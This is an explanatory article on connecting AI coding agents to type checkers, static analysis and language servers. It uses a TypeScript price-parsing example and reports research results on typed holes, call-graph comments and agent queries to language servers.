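# Connecting AI coding tools to type checkers and static analysis

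## What type checkers know about a codebase and language models miss

AI coding tools use a large language model to write or change source code. The simplest complete the line a programmer is typing, while the most capable, called coding agents, repeatedly use tools to search, edit and run code. Static analysis, an older technique that uses no language model, computes facts about a program from its code without running it. A type checker is a static analysis that verifies that the program uses each value only in ways its type allows. For example, it can flag code that multiplies a customer's name by three. Compilers, which translate source code into something a machine can run, often include a type checker. They report problems as diagnostics, which are errors and warnings with their locations in the code.

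A type checker applies fixed rules to the whole program, while a language model relies on the text in its context and the patterns it learned in training. Researchers have tried to combine the two for about a decade, and developers who use coding agents every day have recently taken up the idea too.

### How a model comes to call a method that does not exist

A language model writes code one token at a time, where a token is a fragment of text such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. The network uses the tokens so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The software that runs the model draws the next token from these probabilities, appends it and repeats. No step in this loop checks whether a name exists. The names of a class's methods tend to score highly if the class definition is among the tokens so far.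 Otherwise, the scores depend on what similar code looked like in training.

The definition can be absent from the model's context for several reasons. Many codebases exceed the maximum context length. An agent's context includes only the files it has opened, and it may not have opened the one that contains the definition. Some definitions are not in the repository, because a build tool generates them later.

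*Guiding Language Models of Code with Global Context using Monitors* (Agrawal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in Java. The code to complete calls a method that returns an object of the class `ServerNode.Builder`, and another file defines both the method and the class. The models text-davinci-003 and SantaCoder continued with the identifiers `host` and `port`. Those are sensible names for server properties, but this class has neither, so the compiler stopped with "symbol not found".

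Language models sometimes write code that uses functions or attributes that do not exist, a fault usually called hallucination. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) found nonexistent library features in between 8.1% and 40% of responses to three sets of Python tasks that call for a library. The six models tested, which include GPT-4, Claude 3 and some small open models, are all far behind those of late 2026, so these rates are best treated as historical. The fault also occurs outside benchmarks. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) lists "non-existing function/attribute" among 87 kinds of problem drawn from GitHub commits, shared conversations with AI tools and 20 interviews. The commits were found by searching for messages that blame an AI tool for a fault, so the catalogue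 is good evidence of which problems occur but does not reliably show how common they are.

An agent can open the missing file, or compile the code and read the error, but it is harder to be sure that it has opened every file that matters. The developer Alderson lists invented library functions among the faults of the coding agent Claude Code, along with half-done refactoring, in which the agent changes only some of the affected places.

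### What a compiler computes

One such change is to a function in a small online shop's code. The code is in TypeScript, which adds types to JavaScript, the language of web pages. The function, `parsePrice(text)`, turns a string such as "$4.50" into a number. It used to have the return type `number`, and it returned the special value NaN ("not a number") for text it couldn't read. Its new return type is `number | null`, a union type meaning that the result is either a number or `null`, which marks a missing value. The function has four typed call sites (places in the code that call it) in three files, and one of them uses an import alias. A fifth call goes through a value of type `any`, which TypeScript doesn't check, and a configuration file contains the function's name as a string.

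```ts
// src/price.ts
export function parsePrice(text: string): number | null {  // was: number
  const value = parseFloat(text.replace("$", ""));
  return Number.isNaN(value) ? null : value;
}

// src/cart.ts
import { parsePrice } from "./price";
import { addTax } from "./tax";               // addTax(amount: number): number
export function lineTotal(text: string, quantity: number): number {
  const unit: number = parsePrice(text);      // call 1
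  return unit * quantity;
}
export function withTax(text: string): number {
  return addTax(parsePrice(text));            // call 2
}

// src/invoice.ts
import { parsePrice as toAmount } from "./price";
export function invoiceLine(text: string): string {
  return toAmount(text).toFixed(2);           // call 3
}

// src/budget.ts
import { parsePrice } from "./price";
export function readLimit(text: string): number {
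  return parsePrice(text);                    // call 4
}

// src/preview.ts
export function preview(helpers: any, text: string): string {
  return helpers.parsePrice(text).toFixed(2); // call 5
}

// config/columns.json
{ "price": "parsePrice" }
```

The front end of a compiler analyses source code before any translation. It first parses the characters into a syntax tree. For call 1, the tree contains a declaration of a variable named `unit`, with the type annotation `number` and a call with one argument as its initial value. At this point, `parsePrice` is still only a string of characters.

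Name resolution then links each name to its declaration. It follows call 1 to the import line and then to the function in `price.ts`. It follows call 3 from `toAmount` through the alias to the same function, although the two names have nothing in common.

Once the names are resolved, the type checker works out a type for every expression. The argument `text` is a `string`, as the function requires. The call has the type `number | null`, but the variable `unit` accepts only a `number`, so the checker reports error 2322: "Type 'number | null' is not assignable to type 'number'."

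The type of a variable can also depend on where the function uses it. Data-flow analysis follows a value along possible execution paths, from where it is set to where it is used. Suppose a developer stores the result of `parsePrice` in a variable `price` and adds the line `if (price === null) return 0;`. After that line, `price` can only be a number, so the checker accepts `price * quantity`. *Everyday Types*, a chapter of TypeScript's official handbook, calls this narrowing.

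An analyser can also use the resolved names to build a call graph, a map of which functions call which others. Here `lineTotal`, `withTax`, `invoiceLine` and `readLimit` all call `parsePrice`. The analyser can trace calls back to these four functions, and then to their callers, to find the code that the change could affect through calls it can resolve. When a program picks a function at run time, the analyser has to include a call to every candidate or leave the call out.

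The analysis also has to work on unfinished code, because an editor analyses a file while someone is still typing. Agrawal and colleagues describe the standard technique, a partial syntax tree with a special node for the missing code. In their Java example, everything after the last dot is missing, but the analysis still resolves the expression before the dot to `ServerNode.Builder`. It can then look up which methods of that class may follow.

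### What a language server exposes

Each editor once needed its own analysis of each language. Microsoft's introduction for developers, *Language Server Protocol*, gives the example of C++ support in Eclipse, which is written in Java because Eclipse is. Visual Studio Code would have needed the same support written again in TypeScript. A language server avoids this duplication by running as a background program that responds to queries about code. The Language Server Protocol (LSP) standardizes the format of the queries and responses. The Visual Studio Code team began work on a common protocol after connecting two different language servers to their editor. *Large Language Models and Language Server Protocol* (Schena, Mustafin and Kotovich, 2026) reports that the official website now lists 302 server implementations and 65 client implementations.

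In a normal session, the editor notifies the server when the user opens a file and again at each edit. The server updates its analysis and sends back diagnostics. It sends other facts only on request. In Microsoft's sample exchange, the editor requests the definition of the symbol at line 3, character 12 of `use.cpp`, and the server returns line 0, characters 4 to 11 of `provide.cpp`. Both messages identify code by its position in a file, while syntax trees and compiler symbols stay inside the server. Microsoft counts this among the reasons for the protocol's success, since a cursor position means the same thing in every language. Positions suit a person with a mouse better than a language model, which has to supply the right line and column and then open the file to read what is there.

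These are the operations that matter most for the shop:

| Operation | Result for `parsePrice` |
|---|---|
| Definition | From `toAmount` in call 3, the function in `price.ts` |
| References | The declaration, the three imports and calls 1 to 4 |
| Hover | The signature, with the return type `number \| null` |
| Diagnostics | One type error at each of calls 1 to 4 |
| Rename | Edits to the declaration, the imports and calls 1, 2 and 4 |

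Rename correctly leaves `toAmount` unchanged because the alias still works. It also leaves call 5 and the configuration file unchanged, so both then refer to a function that no longer exists. Servers support different features, so the client and server exchange lists of their capabilities.

### What no analyser can decide

A checker is sound if it never accepts a program that lacks the property it checks, and complete if it never rejects a program that has it. Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is both sound and complete for questions about what a program does when it runs. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless the property is trivial, meaning that all programs have it or none does.

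The shop's question of whether a given function can ever return `null` illustrates the core of the argument. Suppose an analyser could always determine this correctly. For any program P, we could write a function that runs P, ignores its output, and then returns `null`. This function returns `null` exactly when P halts, so the analyser could determine whether any program halts. This is the halting problem, which Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can solve.

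The theorem rules out a perfect analyser, but many imperfect ones are useful. An analyser that always answers yes or no must sometimes reject correct code, accept faulty code, or both. TypeScript's checker errs towards caution at call 1 by rejecting the line even if the shop only ever passes in well-formed prices and `null` never occurs.

By design, TypeScript also errs in the other direction, accepting some programs whose values don't match their declared types. *Soundness*, a page of TypeScript's official documentation, defines soundness as the compiler's ability to guarantee a value's type at run time, and gives cases where TypeScript cannot do this. For example, the line `const usersAge = ("23" as any) as number` compiles and leaves a string in a variable of type `number`, and the compiled program has no check that would catch it. *Safe & Efficient Gradual Typing for TypeScript* (Rastogi,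 Swamy and colleagues, 2014) explains that the type systems for JavaScript of that period gave up soundness to cope with large programs, existing code and popular programming habits. The same researchers built a sound mode for TypeScript, with stricter rules and some run-time checks, which shows that Rice's theorem does not make this gap unavoidable. TypeScript's designers accept it in return for simplicity and ease of use.

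These habits are those of gradual typing, in which programmers give types to some parts of a program and not others. This lets a team convert an old JavaScript project file by file. Python has had optional type annotations since version 3.5. Where an annotation is missing, TypeScript infers a type if it can and usually falls back on `any` if it can't. Code can do anything with a value of type `any`, including read any property, call it as a function, or assign it to a variable of another type. Reading a property or calling the value gives another `any`, so a single such value can switch off checking for a long stretch of code. In call 5, `helpers` is `any`, so `helpers.parsePrice` and its result are too, and nothing connects the line to `price.ts`. An option makes the compiler report each silent fallback to `any`, but a programmer or a model can still write `any` explicitly, and the standard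 function for reading JSON data returns `any` even in a careful project.

How much this matters in practice depends on the language and the code. Miranda-Pena and colleagues ran static tools over their models' faulty Python and caught between 16% and 70% of all errors. They also checked cases by hand for errors that no static method could plausibly catch, and estimated that static analysis could catch at most between 48.5% and 77%. Python is a hard case because so much of its code has no type annotations. Static tools should catch more in a fully annotated TypeScript project, though these figures don't show how much more.

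### The type checker against text search

Coding agents commonly navigate a codebase with text search tools such as grep, which match characters without resolving what a name refers to. A search for `parsePrice` in the shop returns nine lines. Five of them are the declaration, three imports and the string in the configuration file. The other four are calls 1, 2, 4 and 5, whereas the type checker reports a different set of four calls.

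| Place | Text search for `parsePrice` | Type checker |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration and three imports | found | no error |
| Calls 1, 2 and 4 | found | error |
| Call 3, through the alias | missed | error |
| Call 5, through `any` | found | missed |
| String in the configuration file | found | missed |

An agent that relied on the search alone could overlook call 3, unless it noticed the alias in the import line and searched again for `toAmount`. If the function had a common name, the agent would also have to sort through comments and unrelated functions. *On Accelerating Grounded Code Development for Research* (2026) notes that text search cannot distinguish the different roles of one identifier. An agent that relied on the type checker alone would fix four calls and get a clean result, but call 5 would still crash on the first unreadable price because `null` has no `toFixed` method. Xu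 (2026) points out in *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?* that renaming has the same problem, because a complete rename has to reach comments and strings, which a language server's references exclude by construction.

The four errors also depend on the `strictNullChecks` option. When it is off, TypeScript allows `null` wherever it expects a number, so the change to `parsePrice` produces no errors. Strict mode includes this option and is on by default in the current version, according to Microsoft's *Announcing TypeScript 7.0* (2026). A project can still turn it off.

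Even in strict mode, the list of type errors can omit affected calls. The checker would have accepted a call such as `parsePrice(text) === 0`, or one that put the result into a message to the customer, who might then have read "Price: null". The server's references operation would list such calls but would not show what the shop should do when it cannot read a price. Writing `parsePrice(text) ?? 0` at call 1 passes the checker, but it replaces `null` with zero, so the customer gets the goods for free.

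### From autocompletion to coding agents

*Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback* (Zhang, 2025) gives perhaps the sharpest statement of the proposal. It argues that coding agents fail when "text-level guesses outrun program facts", and that compilers, type checkers and language servers already compute those facts. According to the proposal, a model given these facts can reason about the whole program instead of the few files in its context. Some would also let such an agent merge its changes without human review, but that requires additional premises. For the shop, the more modest version holds for calls 1 to 4 but fails for call 5 and the configuration file, where the analyser has no facts to provide.

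The earliest precursor of the idea is autocompletion, in which the editor works out a variable's type when a programmer types a dot after it, then lists the methods that exist. Machine learning was brought in, conversely, to supply facts that the analysis lacked. Gradual typing had left much code without type annotations, and Wei (2023), in *Combining Static Analysis with Deep Learning for Type Inference and Code Editing*, traces the attempts to predict them. JSNice used a statistical model to predict them for JavaScript in 2015, and in 2018 DeepTyper used a neural network that processed the program as a sequence of tokens.

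A sequence of tokens did not give models enough information to predict types, because the type of a parameter often depends on how distant code uses the function. Wei's LambdaNet (2020) therefore used static analysis to build a graph of how the types in a program depend on one another, and ran a neural network over the graph. TypeWriter and HiTyper used a type checker to check the model's predictions and avoid types that cause errors. TypeT5 (2023) used static analysis to choose which pieces of a project to include in the model's context, and Wei's next system, Coeditor, did the same for code edits. By then, the analyser was mainly supplying information to the model. In the same year, Agrawal and colleagues introduced monitor-guided decoding, which connects a model to language servers while it generates code.

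Coding agents then brought back a problem that editors had solved, because they worked in a terminal and searched code as text. Alderson compares this to programming "like it's 1995". Alderson's remedy was a command-line tool that lists every public method of a C# project and its libraries, with types, in files the agent can search. During 2026, language servers themselves became tools for agents. *SWE-Master* (2026) describes LSP as moving from supporting editors to supporting agents. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) presents OpenDev, an agent with six tools for working with symbols, including one for finding references and one for renaming. In June, Microsoft (2026) noted that TypeScript's new language server is easy to run in most editors and in Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent.

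Type checkers have also become faster, which is useful when an agent might run one after every edit. Microsoft measured a full build of Visual Studio Code, a large TypeScript program, at 125.7 seconds with TypeScript 6 and 10.6 seconds with TypeScript 7.

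## Putting facts from static analysis into the prompt

The simplest way to give a model the facts it lacks is to look them up beforehand and add them to the prompt, the text the model receives before it writes. This works without retraining the model or giving it new tools. The hard part is choosing which facts to include, because an analyser can compute far more facts about a large project than a model can use well.

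### What `parsePrice` would get

Suppose a developer has changed the return type of `parsePrice` and wants a model to write the new body. A tool first needs the expected type, which is the type of value the new body must return. It can then collect the definitions of the types involved, the signatures of existing functions that might help, the functions that call `parsePrice` (its callers) and the functions it is likely to call (its callees).

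TypeScript's language server has no direct query for the expected type, but a small trick gets it. The tool adds the line `declare function _<T>(): T;`, which declares a function whose return type is whatever its surroundings require. It then writes `return _();` in the gap and asks the server for the hover text, which gives the type as `number | null`. The finished prompt could look like this:

```text
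Replace the line "return _();" with a working body. Reply only with code.

// src/price.ts
export function parsePrice(text: string): number | null {
  return _();
}

// Expected type at the gap: number | null
// Project types involved: none
// Project functions that may help: none

// Callers of parsePrice
// src/cart.ts, lineTotal
const unit: number = parsePrice(text);
return unit * quantity;
// src/cart.ts, withTax
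return addTax(parsePrice(text));
// src/invoice.ts, invoiceLine (imports parsePrice as toAmount)
return toAmount(text).toFixed(2);
// src/budget.ts, readLimit
return parsePrice(text);
```

Two of the headings are empty because `parsePrice` uses only built-in types. If the shop had its own `Price` type, with an amount and a currency, the prompt would also contain the definitions of `Price` and the currency type. The list of callers is the most informative part here. It includes the call through the alias but not the call through `any`.

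These facts don't include the format of the price strings. The body given earlier for `parsePrice` satisfies every type in the prompt, but it turns "$1,200.00" into 1 because `parseFloat` stops parsing at the comma.

### Typed holes

The trick with `_()` comes from *Statically Contextualizing Large Language Models with Typed Holes* (Blinn, Li and colleagues, 2024), the most careful study of this kind of prompt. The study mainly uses Hazel, a research language whose editor fills every gap in a program with a typed hole, a placeholder with an expected type. Hazel's language server can therefore analyse a program at any moment while someone is writing it.

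The running example is a painting app in which the user picks an emoji and stamps it on a grid. The missing code is the function `update`, which takes the app's current state (a `Model`) and something the user did (an `Action`) and returns the new state. The names `Model` and `Action` are common enough that a language model can guess what the types are for, but it can't guess what they contain. Without the definitions, GPT-4 made up an "undo" action that the app doesn't have.

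The selection has two parts. For the types, the server starts from the type of the hole, `(Model, Action) -> Model`, and looks up the definitions of `Model` and `Action`. Those mention `Grid`, `Emoji`, `Row` and `Col`, so it looks these up too, and continues until only built-in types remain. Any correct completion has to respect these definitions, but it doesn't have to follow code that merely looks similar.

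Choosing the functions takes more judgement, and the algorithm does it in three steps:

1. It makes a list of target types, consisting of the type of the hole and the parts of that type, down to two levels. For `update` these are the function type itself, `Model`, `Grid`, `Emoji` and a list of `Emoji`. Plain built-in types such as strings don't count, since so many library functions return them that the type gives no clue to which ones matter.
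2. It goes through everything in scope at the hole and keeps each value that has a target type, each function that returns one and each tuple that contains one.
3. It gives every candidate a score of 1, reduced if parts of its type are unknown, and breaks ties in favour of definitions closer to the hole. At most ten candidates go into the prompt.

For the painting app, this finds the initial state and the helpers `updateGrid`, `clearGrid` and `fillRowInGrid`. In the shop, the rule about built-in types would rightly leave out `addTax`, which returns a number but has nothing to do with reading prices. The prompt presents each function as ordinary code with an empty body. An earlier version used an ellipsis for the body, and the models tended to write an ellipsis instead of code.

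To test the method, Blinn and colleagues wrote five small web apps from scratch, so that no model could have seen them in training. They called the set MVUBench. In each app, the model has to write `update` from its header and a one-line comment, and 10 to 15 tests check the result. The researchers drew 20 completions for each setting from GPT-4 and from StarCoder2, a small open model, and then repeated the experiment in TypeScript. They also tried vector retrieval, a common method that turns pieces of code into lists of numbers and picks the pieces closest to the code being written. These are the average shares of tests passed on the first attempt:

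| Added to the prompt | Hazel, GPT-4 | TypeScript, GPT-4 | TypeScript, StarCoder2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Function signatures | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Type definitions | 12% | 53% | 17% |
| Type definitions and signatures | 48% | 73% | 42% |
| Similar code (vector retrieval) | 10% | 15% | 1% |
| All the app's code | 54% | 70% | 53% |

Signatures helped a lot, but only when the prompt also included the type definitions. Without those definitions, the model has no list of the actions its code must handle, and helper functions don't make up for that. With types, signatures and up to two rounds of error messages, GPT-4 scored 76% in Hazel and 80% in TypeScript. More facts did not always help the smaller model, StarCoder2. Adding signatures cut its score on the Hazel to-do list app from 15% to 5%, apparently because it used functions that had a suitable type but the wrong purpose.

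The jump from 0% to 73% overstates what a programmer would have gained, even at the time. The starting point was a header and a comment, whereas a real file usually has some relevant code near the cursor, and in these apps the right helper functions already existed. The test is also weak evidence on whether selecting facts beats including everything, because the apps were so small that the selected facts averaged 890 characters and the full code 1,370. Vector retrieval did badly in Hazel largely because one fragment of the to-do app contained the word `Model` twice and so was retrieved for every task. The test used the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which could take only about 8,000 tokens at once, so the percentages are out of date, but the selection method doesn't depend on the model.

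### ChatLSP

In the TypeScript experiment, the researchers had to select the function signatures by hand because the server offered no way to list what is in scope at a given position. Even retrieving the type definitions took a series of "go to type definition" and hover requests. The Language Server Protocol was designed to fill an editor's menus and pop-ups, so it provides no way to request much of the information a prompt needs, even though the server has it.

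Blinn and colleagues therefore proposed ChatLSP, an extension of the protocol with five new methods, each of which returns text that can go straight into a prompt:

| Method | What it returns |
|---|---|
| `expectedType` | The expected type at the cursor |
| `retrieveRelevantTypes` | Type definitions that may matter there |
| `retrieveRelevantHeaders` | Signatures that may matter there |
| `errorReport` | The current errors, in a form suited to a model |
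| `aiTutorial` | A short lesson on the language, for models that have seen little of it |

The proposal lets each server decide what is relevant. That seems right, since the server for a language with rich types can make a much better selection than a general-purpose tool could. However, somebody has to write the selection logic for every language.

### Types, similar code and callers

Other context is sometimes more valuable to add than type definitions. *Enhancing Repository-Level Code Generation with Integrated Contextual Information* (Pan, Hu and colleagues, 2024) presents CatCoder, a tool for Java and Rust that combines types with similar code from the same project. CatCoder gets the types connected to the missing function from a language server and lists their fields and method signatures. It goes only one step out from the starting types, because the number of types can grow exponentially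 with each step.

With CodeLlama-13B, a model from 2023, 44.7% of first attempts at the Java tasks passed the tests. Leaving out the types reduced this to 39.5%, and leaving out the similar code reduced it to 27.5%. On the Rust tasks, leaving out the similar code also lowered the pass rate more than leaving out the types. This appears to be the opposite of the result in Hazel, but the projects were different. A mature library often contains a function very similar to the missing one, while MVUBench excluded the other apps' `update` functions from the code available for retrieval.

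Type facts help correct what the model copies from similar code. In one Java task, the model had to write `addSerializer`, and the most similar code was `addKeySerializer`. Given only the similar code, it copied the pattern and the wrong field, `_keySerializers`. When the prompt also listed the class's fields, it chose the right one, `_serializers`. In another task, the model used every method correctly but still failed because it didn't check for `null`. An ordinary Java type doesn't show whether a value can be `null`, so the type facts could not have shown that the check was needed.

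Callers add something that neither types nor similar code contain, namely what the rest of the program does with the result. Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *In Line with Context*, present a tool called InlineCoder that makes this explicit. The model first writes a draft. The tool then pastes the draft into each caller in place of the call, with the caller's arguments substituted for the parameters and each `return` turned into an assignment. For `lineTotal` in the shop, the result would be roughly this:

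```ts
const value = parseFloat(text.replace("$", ""));
result = Number.isNaN(value) ? null : value;
const unit: number = result;
return unit * quantity;
```

The `null` and the multiplication were in different files and are now two lines apart. InlineCoder also searches the project for functions whose names match the calls in the draft. In one example, the draft contained its own depth-first search, and InlineCoder found an existing function that did the same thing.

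On DevEval, a set of Python tasks, InlineCoder with the model DeepSeek-V3 produced code whose text was 70.5% similar to the original, against 66.2% for the benchmark's ordinary prompt. Without the callers, the figure fell to 65.1%, and without the callees, to 65.9%. Hu and colleagues chose not to run tests because the outcomes varied with the test environment, so it is unclear how much more of the code works. *Effective and Efficient Context Retrieval via Partial Dependency Graph* (2026) also favours following dependencies over looking for similar code. Its tool, DyCoder, beat similarity-based methods by 4.1% to 98.6% on DevEval, and one of the paper's examples shows a similar function misleading the model.

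All these tools need a known location for the missing code. People who ask for a change in a large project often don't know where the code belongs, and an overview is then more useful than facts about one gap. *Building a better repository map with tree sitter* (2023) describes the overview that Aider, an open-source coding tool, sends with each request. Aider uses the parser tree-sitter to find where the code defines and uses each name. It builds a graph with files as nodes and their dependencies as edges, applies a ranking algorithm to it, and lists the most heavily used classes and signatures, up to a default limit of 1,000 tokens.

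Because the map needs only a parser, it takes little compute to build and works for many languages, but it is also less exact than a type checker. The sample map in Aider's post lists two methods called `run` in different classes, and syntax alone is often not enough to tell which one a call refers to. The post gives no measurements of how much the map helps.

### Call links as comments in the source files

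The best recent evidence comes from Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?*, and it concerns a modern coding agent. Their system, CodeAnchor, analyses a Python project in advance and writes the results into the source files as comments. Translated to the shop, the comment above `parsePrice` would look like this:

```ts
// === Function Annotation ===
// function parsePrice
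// used by: lineTotal, withTax, invoiceLine, readLimit
```

The comments also list what each function calls, which classes inherit from which, and what each file imports. The agent's instructions don't mention the comments, but it keeps using text search and comes across them that way.

This could combine the strengths of text search and name resolution. The comment above `invoiceLine` would list `parsePrice` among the functions it calls, so a text search for `parsePrice` would find the call through the alias. It would also still find the call through `any`, which the analyser misses.

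Lin and colleagues tested CodeAnchor with OpenAI's agent Codex and the model GPT-5.1-codex. They used 274 tasks from SWE-bench Lite and the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, two benchmarks built from real GitHub issues. The agent had to name the functions that needed changing, and it succeeded on a task only if its top five suggestions included all of them.

| Comments in the files | Lite: all functions in top five | Lite: input tokens | Verified: all functions in top five | Verified: input tokens |
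|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2% | 406,000 | 61.9% | 567,000 |
| Call, inheritance and import links | 85.4% | 446,000 | 63.1% | 618,000 |
| The same, plus data flow and configuration | 85.4% | 530,000 | 62.9% | 647,000 |
| Incoming links only | 82.4% | 566,000 | 63.3% | 620,000 |

With the basic links, the agent gained 2.2 points on Lite and 1.2 on Verified, or about six more tasks on each, but used 9 to 10% more input tokens. It made about 1.5 fewer tool calls per task. It was slightly less likely to put the right file first, because it sometimes visited a neighbouring file before following a link to the target.

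A task about axis labels in the plotting library Matplotlib shows how the links help. Without comments, the agent reached a small private helper and searched for the class that contained it. The search returned 47 matches, and the agent missed the right one. With comments, the helper's annotation listed its class and the two functions that used it, which were the two that needed fixing.

#### From finding the code to repairing it

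To test whether finding the right functions leads to more repairs, Lin and colleagues used the 80 Verified tasks where adding comments to the files changed the top five suggestions. They gave the same repair agent each list of suggestions. It fixed 38 tasks with the original suggestions and 48, including the same 38, with the suggestions from the commented files. The ten extra repairs raise the repair rate by 12.5 percentage points on these 80 tasks, but by only about 2 points over all 500, assuming that nothing changes on the other 420.

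Even 2 points may be too high as a general estimate. *LocAgent* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test with Claude 3.5, an older model. The method raised the share of tasks with all target functions in the top five by 15 points, from 58.4% to 73.4%. The share of issues repaired at the first attempt rose by only 1.6 points, since an agent can find the right place to work and still write the wrong fix.

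#### Variation between runs

Lin and colleagues regard the main benefit of the comments as reducing the variation between a coding agent's runs on the same task. They ran 50 tasks from each subset ten times. On Lite, the average success rate rose from 74.0% to 77.2% with comments, and the standard deviation between runs roughly halved, from 4.3 points to 2.2. But after ten attempts, the agent had solved 90% of the tasks at least once both with and without comments. This fits their view that the comments help the agent succeed more consistently but don't enable it to solve new tasks.

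The evidence for the halving itself is weaker. The variance within tasks fell only from 0.073 to 0.063. If the tasks vary independently, that would reduce the standard deviation of the overall score from about 3.8 points to 3.5. With only ten runs, a good part of the reported difference could therefore be due to chance. On Verified, the drop in variance within tasks was not statistically significant.

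#### Too many links

Adding data flow and configuration links brought no overall gain and used up to 19% more tokens than the basic links. The added links helped solve 3 tasks on Lite and 15 on Verified that otherwise failed, in which a value passed through several functions before causing a problem, but results on other tasks got worse.

One cause was helper functions that much of the project uses. Their names appear in so many comments that they crowd the search results, and the agent spends its time in utility code unrelated to the bug. In the Verified projects, 23% of functions had more than ten links, compared with 8% in Lite. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend that large projects with many such helpers keep only incoming links, which show where a function is used but not what it uses. Their figures support this only weakly. On Verified, keeping only incoming links beat keeping all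 links by 0.2 points, or about one task. On Lite, it did worse than having no comments and increased the number of tool calls from 35 to 55.

### A separate graph against text search

A tool can also keep the links in a graph for the agent to search, instead of writing them into the files. In LocAgent, by Chen and colleagues, the graph has a node for every directory, file, class and function, and edges for containment, imports, calls and inheritance. The agent has separate tools for finding nodes by keyword, following edges over several steps and reading the code. With Claude 3.5, LocAgent ranked all target functions in the top five for 73.4% of the 274 Lite tasks, compared with 68.3% for OpenHands and 64.2% for SWE-agent, two general coding agents that relied on text search and opening files.

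A year later the order had reversed. When Lin and colleagues ran LocAgent and Codex on the same tasks with the same model and limits, LocAgent reached 59.5%, while Codex, using plain text search, reached 83.2%. Newer models have evidently become very good at searching text.

The comparison is between two complete agents, so it does not show that call graphs themselves are harmful. LocAgent also scored 14 points below its own earlier result despite using a newer model, which suggests that its tools and instructions suited the older model better. The comments in CodeAnchor contain much the same links as LocAgent's graph and helped a little, so what matters seems to be how the agent gets the facts. LocAgent's own tests support this. With a small model trained for the task, removing the tool for following graph edges lowered the score by 5 points, while removing keyword search lowered it by 18.

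### Fixed facts or facts on demand

A tool that puts facts in the prompt has to predict what the model will need, and irrelevant facts use up tokens and distract the model. An agent that fetches facts itself can wait until it has worked out what it needs, but it has to choose to fetch them, and agents given an optional call-graph tool mostly don't use it. CodeAnchor falls between these two approaches because its facts are fixed, but the agent reads them only where it is already looking.

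Two studies suggest that fixed written guidance has limited value for current agents. Many projects now have a file, such as AGENTS.md, that describes their conventions and that some agents load at the start of every session. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that such files don't significantly improve performance. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, compared no guidance, guidance in every prompt and guidance in files the agent could choose to open. Claude Code passed 53%, 56% and 56% of its runs respectively, and Codex 59%, 57% and 53%. With at most 17 tasks per agent, the study would often have missed even a large effect. Its analysis of near misses is more informative, and found that the agents mostly failed because of coding mistakes and seldom because they lacked a fact about the project. Still, these files contain advice from people, and a list of a function's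 callers from static analysis might help more.

Longer contexts have weakened one argument for careful selection. GPT-5-mini, one of the models in the InlineCoder tests, accepts 400,000 tokens, about fifty times as many as the GPT-4 that Blinn and colleagues used. Many small projects now fit entirely in a prompt, but models may not be able to use so much text. In *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing*, Raju, Ji and colleagues (2026) gave models a 64,000-token prompt that included every file needed for the fix and asked for a patch in a single response. GPT-5-nano solved none of 100 tasks and Qwen3-Coder-30B solved 7%, although GPT-5-nano solved 31% when it worked as an agent in short steps. Both are small models, and some of their patches failed because of wrong line numbers, which an agent with an editing tool can avoid. The result may not hold for the strongest models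 of late 2026.

A longer context gives the model more text but doesn't analyze it. Even with the whole shop project in the prompt, the model would still have to work out that `toAmount` is `parsePrice`. That is easy in a project of this size but harder among thousands of files, so the few facts that any correct answer must respect are still worth including: the expected type, the definitions behind it and the known callers. The agent can query for most other facts when it needs them. It also needs new queries after edits, because each edit can change the types and callers described in the prompt.

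## Letting an agent query a language server

Several coding agents now let the model query a language server while it works, often as an option the user has to set up. Measurements support the common argument that exact answers from these queries save tokens, but only for some tasks.

### One query from start to finish

Suppose the agent needs to find every call to `parsePrice`. Its software first launches the language server as a separate process. The two programs then connect and agree on how to count the characters in a line. OpenDev, the agent presented in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, picks the server by the file's extension and starts it only at the first query, so sessions without such queries avoid the overhead.

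The server then has to build an index. It reads the project's files and records which declaration each name refers to. Until the server has read `invoice.ts`, the index won't include that file's call to `parsePrice`.

Next, the model has to specify the symbol. It knows the function by name, while the protocol identifies it by position, so the agent's software has to translate. In OpenDev, the model can supply a full name such as `MyClass.method`, the last part alone, or a pattern such as `My*`. If several symbols match, the lookup tool returns them all with their full names and the first 200 characters of each body, and the model chooses one. The software then sends the server a request like this:

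```json
{
  "method": "textDocument/references",
  "params": {
    "textDocument": { "uri": "file:///shop/src/price.ts" },
    "position": { "line": 1, "character": 16 },
    "context": { "includeDeclaration": false }
  }
}
```

The protocol counts from zero. The comment with the file name is line 0 of `price.ts`, and `parsePrice` starts at character 16 of the next line. The server returns a list of locations. Without the imports, and counted from one as editors display them, they are:

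```text
src/cart.ts:5:24
src/cart.ts:9:17
src/invoice.ts:4:10
src/budget.ts:4:10
```

The list includes the call through the alias, but it contains no code. To learn what each call does with the result, the agent has to open three files. Some tools save it the trouble by adding the text of each line:

```text
src/cart.ts:5      const unit: number = parsePrice(text);
src/cart.ts:9      return addTax(parsePrice(text));
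src/invoice.ts:4   return toAmount(text).toFixed(2);
src/budget.ts:4    return parsePrice(text);
```

A text search already returns lines in this form. The difference affects cost because opening a file usually takes another turn, and every turn sends the model the whole conversation again.

Finally, the agent edits the calls, and its software sends the changed text to the server. If repairing call 1 adds a line to `cart.ts`, call 2 moves from line 9 to line 10, and the location from the earlier query is wrong. Editing each file from the bottom up avoids this, and OpenDev's rename tool works in that order.

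### What agents switch on by default

Claude Code searches text by default. On macOS and Linux, it runs `find` and `grep` through the shell. It also has a built-in LSP tool, but according to Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, the tool stays inactive until the user installs a plugin for the programming language. The user also has to install the language server, and the tool isn't available in cloud sessions. Once active, it can find definitions, references and implementations, look up types, list symbols and trace which functions call which. It also reports type errors after each edit.

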